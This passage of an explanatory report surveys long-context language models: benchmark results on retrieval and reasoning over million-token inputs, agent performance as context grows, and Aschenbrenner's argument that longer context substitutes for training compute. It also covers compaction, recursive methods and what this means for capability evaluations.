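| Version | Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | GPT-5.4 | | 36.6% |
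| OpenAI's | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| OpenAI's | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Google's | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Google's | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.3% | 26.6% |
| Google's | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 54.0% |

The score for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, is from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai. OpenAI published its other two scores in September. Its best result near a million tokens thus rose from about a third to nearly perfect in six months. Willison commented that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

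The scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) doubled from one Flash model to the next but still fell steeply as inputs grew longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the following model improved again at 128,000 tokens, to 97.0%, but gives no score at a million tokens, although the model accepts that many.

### Reasoning over the whole input

Even eight needles test only finding and copying. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested a wider range of abilities in May 2026. They ran 26 models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra, which did not yet exist. They tested seven abilities at lengths up to a million tokens, starting at 8,000 for six of them and at 32,000 for code:

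- three basic ones, namely finding a passage (eight-needle MRCR), combining scattered facts, and reasoning in several steps
- four closer to real use, namely finding the evidence for a question, learning to label items from examples, working with code, and remembering a long conversation.

An eighth category, "holistic assessment", consists of questions about real documents at their natural length. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the average for the basic abilities $B$, the average for the applied ones $C$, and the holistic score $S$:

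$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/B + 1/C + 1/S}$$

A harmonic mean is close to its lowest component, so a model cannot make up for one bad category with two good ones. Huang and colleagues calculated one score averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another averaged over lengths up to a million. In the million-token score, the two longest lengths carry about 63% of the weight for an ability tested at all eight lengths.

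Models lost an average of 24.3% of their score when the maximum input length rose from 128,000 to a million tokens, with individual losses from 8.5% to 60.5%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the models' window sizes. When an input was too long for a model, the test program cut out the middle, and the model had to answer without it.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Score up to 128K | Score up to 1M | Relative loss |
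|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1 million | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 200,000 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The average of 24.3% is therefore a poor guide to losses inside a window of a million tokens, where the four models in the table lost between 8.5% and 17.4%. Those figures slightly understate the loss because they include the holistic score, which is the same in both calculations and so cannot fall. On the three basic abilities alone, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 23%.

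The loss also depends on which ability is tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding passages dropped from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning from examples stayed at 98. Code scores fell little for nearly all models, though some were already low, such as GPT-5.2's 41 points at up to 128,000 tokens. Scores for finding passages and finding evidence fell the most across the 26 models. Since GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved OpenAI's test of finding passages, the newest models probably lose less overall than those in *ATLAS*.

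Models that are good at retrieval are not always good at applied tasks. At up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on the basic abilities and 12th on the applied ones, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, ranked 18th on the basic abilities and 6th on the applied ones. In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generation on 1,500 English and Chinese tasks that used real documents and ran up to 256,000 tokens. They found that the effective context was usually shorter than the advertised one.

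GraphWalks, which *ATLAS* uses to test reasoning in several steps, comes closest to testing whether a model can use the whole input at once. The prompt is a long list of one-way links between points, such as "A leads to B", in no useful order. The model might have to name every point exactly three steps from A. To do this, it must find every link that starts at A, then follow the links from the points it reaches, and repeat this for a third step. Any link may matter, and missing one early on can make the model miss many later points. The score reflects both missing and wrong answers.

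Anthropic's models have also improved on this test. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4 in June 2026, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Both scores are well short of perfect, although a few lines of ordinary code can solve the problem without error.

Reasoning before answering seems to help with long inputs. In *ATLAS*, 11 of the 15 models that write out their reasoning lost less than 25%, whereas the models that don't write it out lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. But reasoning models also tend to be newer and may have larger windows, so this comparison is weak on its own. Epoch AI's data allow a better comparison, because they include some models twice, apparently with and without an allowance of 8,000 tokens for reasoning. With the allowance, the 80% length of Claude Opus 4 rose from 2,530 to 10,562 tokens,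 and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18,442 to 141,892. However, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step helped little, and sometimes did harm, if the model had not been trained to reason this way.

### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task using tools such as email or a database, filling its context window as it goes. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured how this growing context affects an agent's success. They built 15 kinds of task in simulated versions of common services. In one, the agent has to collect the details of a student's final exams from course pages and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet in chronological order. Some courses have no exam, and the student is exempt from some exams. The researchers keep the instructions the same but add courses, announcements and emails to vary the amount of relevant material from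 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. A program checks the result, and a run counts as a success only if everything is right.

The February 2026 tests covered seven models, three from the large American companies and four open ones from China. The table gives the share of successful runs for four of the seven.

| Model | Window (tokens) | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
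| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Lack of space cannot be the main reason for the decline. The material did not fit into the smaller windows at the longest setting, but Gemini 3 Flash had four times the space it needed and its score still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%. Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and found that agents with a lot of text in the window forgot earlier instructions, changed small facts when copying them, and stopped looking too soon. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models made hardly any more tool calls, although there was more to read.

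Part of the drop probably occurs because a larger environment usually contains more items to get right, and one mistake makes the whole run fail. An agent that handles each item correctly 98% of the time would complete a task with 5 items in 90% of runs and a task with 50 items in 36%, even if the length of the text had no effect. The figures are therefore a better measure of how reliable these agents were on large tasks than of how well the models read. Zeng and colleagues also found that success rates rose substantially when the software around the model removed old tool results or let the model keep notes outside the context window.

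## The argument that longer context unlocks ability

Longer context plays a part in one of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He added up three sources of progress: more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and what he called unhobbling.

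Unhobbling means removing obstacles that keep a trained model from using ability it already has. Early chatbots had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing they produced. Prompting them to work step by step raised their scores without changing their weights. Aschenbrenner included context length among his six examples of unhobbling. The others were training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, software that organises a model's work, tools such as a web browser, and general improvements in later training.

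He called more context "effectively a large compute efficiency gain". A small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text, he wrote, can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. His evidence was a chart of how well two Gemini 1.5 models, Pro and the cheaper Flash, predict text at different context lengths. Training a bigger model improves prediction, and so does supplying more of the preceding text. If the extra text lets the small model match the large one, it has replaced some training compute.

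Longer context helps only if the added text is relevant, and a model that predicts text more accurately isn't always better at tasks. For example, a model can predict page 400 of a novel more accurately just because it has seen the characters' names.

Aschenbrenner also expected context to solve what he called the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents, messages or code. A very long window could hold all of that. Step by step, the argument is:

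1. A model can learn from material in its window, much as a new employee learns from documents.
2. A longer window lets it take on longer tasks.
3. Enough context can therefore replace the weeks or months in which a person learns a job.

### Learning from what the window holds

Aschenbrenner's most striking evidence that models learn this way came from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Tanzer and colleagues had built a Kalamang translation test, Machine Translation from One Book. It provides a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. Google's Gemini Team put such materials into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window. Aschenbrenner reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang at human level.

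The person in the comparison was a learner, so "human level" meant a learner's level. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that this person was not fluent and may have learned from the test sentences along the way. In Google's study, the same person also rated the model's translations and their own. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction.

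Aycock and colleagues then asked which part of the book had helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with the correct one in characters and words.

| Material in the window | Length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
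| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the explanations | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

Nearly all the gain came from the examples. When translating into English, the model did slightly better without the explanations. Into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues found that vocabulary accounted for the difference, because scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. This probably also explains why the explanations alone were better than nothing. In one run, the researchers gave the model a few example sentences for each word to be translated, about 800 tokens in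 all, and it scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than with the whole book.

Flash was a small model from 2024, and newer models that reason before answering may learn more from a grammar. The result still matters for the onboarding problem because a staff handbook consists mostly of explanations. A company might do better to give a model a few hundred finished pieces of work.

Research on many-shot in-context learning supports this argument. In this method, the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of solved examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested it in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) on tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types. Raising the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 increased the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token window by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets. Agarwal and colleagues found that many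 examples can also weaken biases from a model's original training, according to *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024).

Most of this gain seems to come from finding examples similar to the new question. Bertsch and colleagues changed the attention so that each example could draw only on others nearby, while the new question could still draw on all of them, and accuracy hardly fell. It should have fallen further if the model had been working out a general rule from the whole set. Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, also stopped improving fairly early on a similar task, and part of their gain came from learning which labels were allowed.

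The benefit also varies by task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that more examples improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning. Many models got much worse at only 16,000 tokens on tasks that require understanding all the examples together.

Models do learn from their context, but there is much stronger evidence that they can copy the pattern of similar cases than that they can apply a written rule to new cases.

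### Long tasks and full windows

An agent's context window fills up with the record of its actions and their results, such as web pages and error messages. If each step adds 2,500 tokens, a million-token window is full after 400 steps.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that worked for much longer than that. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. The first run took 813 hours, during which he kept changing the software around the model. A second run, with the final software left unchanged, took 406.5 hours.

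The agent started to play worse once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, long before its million-token window was full. It tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal. In-context learning may be the cause, since a long record of failed attempts to leave a cave also gives the model many examples of failed actions to copy.

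Zhang's software therefore kept the history short. It replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns, according to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). Every 25 turns, a separate instance of Gemini checked the agent's play for mistakes. For mazes, the agent called another instance with a specialised prompt. This instance often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 50 steps, and in extreme cases 150. A long input was thus less of a problem when the model used it to answer one well-defined question.

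A longer window can help with a long task, but the task doesn't have to fit inside it. In a more recent and larger example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had made a change across Stripe's 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day. Stripe, a payments company, estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. At ten tokens a line, the code comes to about 500 million tokens, or 500 windows of a million.

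### Compaction, notes and recursion

Zhang's summaries are a form of compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary when space runs out. Compaction is simple, but it requires deciding what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. OpenAI notes that each round can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The agent may then retry a fix that already failed.

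With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows. If a test result from hours ago turns out to matter, the model can look it up even if it never noted it. OpenAI launched this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

Notes help only if a model writes useful ones and uses them well. Anthropic tested this by letting its models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the underlying scores, so the size of either gain is unclear.

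Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's prompt outside the window:

1. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and its first few lines.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces.
3. That code can call a language model on each piece, thousands of times if necessary, and store the answers in new variables.
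4. Only a short extract of any printed output enters the main model's window. When the answer is ready, the software returns it from a variable.

They tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the pieces. GPT-5 alone could accept 272,000 tokens.

| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
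| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

The last task is the most informative because its input took up only about an eighth of GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing. A larger window wouldn't have helped, because the model needed a way to go through the pairs systematically, which a program can do with a loop. When Zhang and colleagues also let the calls make further calls, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76.0. The average cost was $0.33 with one level and $0.39 with three, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone.

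The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because the researchers saved money by using a much weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to write the summaries. Some of the gains also did not require recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on the research questions once the text was in a file it could search, but only 4.8 on the pairs. The method also depends on a model that writes reliable code. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 23.1 on the pairs and did slightly worse with more levels of recursion, because its programming errors spread from one call to the next.

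Another design builds recursion into how the model generates text. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model writes a marker to open a subproblem, works on it separately and passes only the answer back. At each step it reads only the part it is working on, so its input can stay short even if the whole computation is very long.

### Context and learning on the job

A model that can find any document may still lack what a person gains from months of practice. The case for longer context starts by comparing the size of a window with how much a person thinks. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, or 240,000 tokens a week. By that measure, a million tokens is about four weeks of thought, and he considered a new employee quite useful after a month.

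A working year would be about 12 million tokens. Serving a window that long would once have been impractical, since the key-value cache of Llama 3.1 70B would need 3.9 TB per user. With the design of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the main cache would need less than 11 GB. If memory is what keeps windows near a million tokens, developers could probably make them much longer.

But a model can store a year of work without learning from it. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before they can say why, and their notes would not pass on that skill. Notes contain only what the writer could put into words, and models seem to learn less from explanations than from examples. A complete record would include the examples, but the Pokémon agent shows that a model can pick up bad habits from its own record.

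Aschenbrenner saw this gap and listed the lack of long-term memory among the ways models were still hobbled. In a footnote on Kalamang, he wrote that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, but models had no equivalent way to move what they learn in context into their weights. He expected synthetic data and reinforcement learning to help, so his forecast did not depend on longer windows alone.

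Training the weights on new material can already work for narrow tasks. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the Kalamang book's sentence pairs in one hour on a single chip. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the same pairs in its window, scored 26.6 and 33.1. Bertsch and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, training all the weights on far more examples than the window could hold gave the best results. They also note that running a separate model for each task can cost more than running one general model with different prompts. Researchers are still looking for efficient ways to train a text's content into the weights, and *SIEVE* (2026) uses Kalamang to test one.

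For now, context is a good substitute for the first weeks of a job, when a new employee mostly needs facts and examples, but a much weaker one for the skill that comes later. Better memory and training may gradually close the gap, just as in-context learning has kept improving since GPT-3 made it famous in 2020.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Aschenbrenner's comparison between context and training compute needs a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps:

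1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute $C$.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that can use a calculator and a search engine. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. Using tools therefore helped more on those tests than training with 20 times as much compute would have.

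Davidson and colleagues surveyed several techniques that work by giving the model more useful text, but they did not measure the effect of a longer context window.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Retrieving text similar to the current passage | over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | under 1.1 times |
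| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on one coding test | about 80 times |

They took these figures from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single one. Most are lower bounds, and each applies only to the test in question. A calculator may improve arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would without helping with poetry, whereas more training tends to help with almost everything. Aschenbrenner cited this survey for typical gains of 5 to 30 times, but gave no figure for context length. The method also fails when no ordinary model can reach the improved score. GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 0.1 to 58.0 with the same weights, and nobody knows how much training would have the same effect.

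Such gains can make a safety test misleading. A developer might test a new model with short prompts and no memory, find that it can't carry out a dangerous task, and release it. A user could then add a library of documents, notes from earlier attempts and software that splits up the work. Aschenbrenner illustrates how large the difference can be with results from METR, which evaluates models. On METR's agent tasks, the original GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released reached 20%, and later training, tools and agent software raised this to nearly 40%.

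Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. The buffer has to cover improvements that other people will make after release, and these can be cheap. The additional training for the techniques in the survey typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Short tests can also make a model look better than it is. An agent that does well for an hour may start repeating itself after a day, as the Pokémon player did. To find out what a deployed agent can do, evaluators need to test it with the documents, memory and software its users will have, and run it for as long as those users will.
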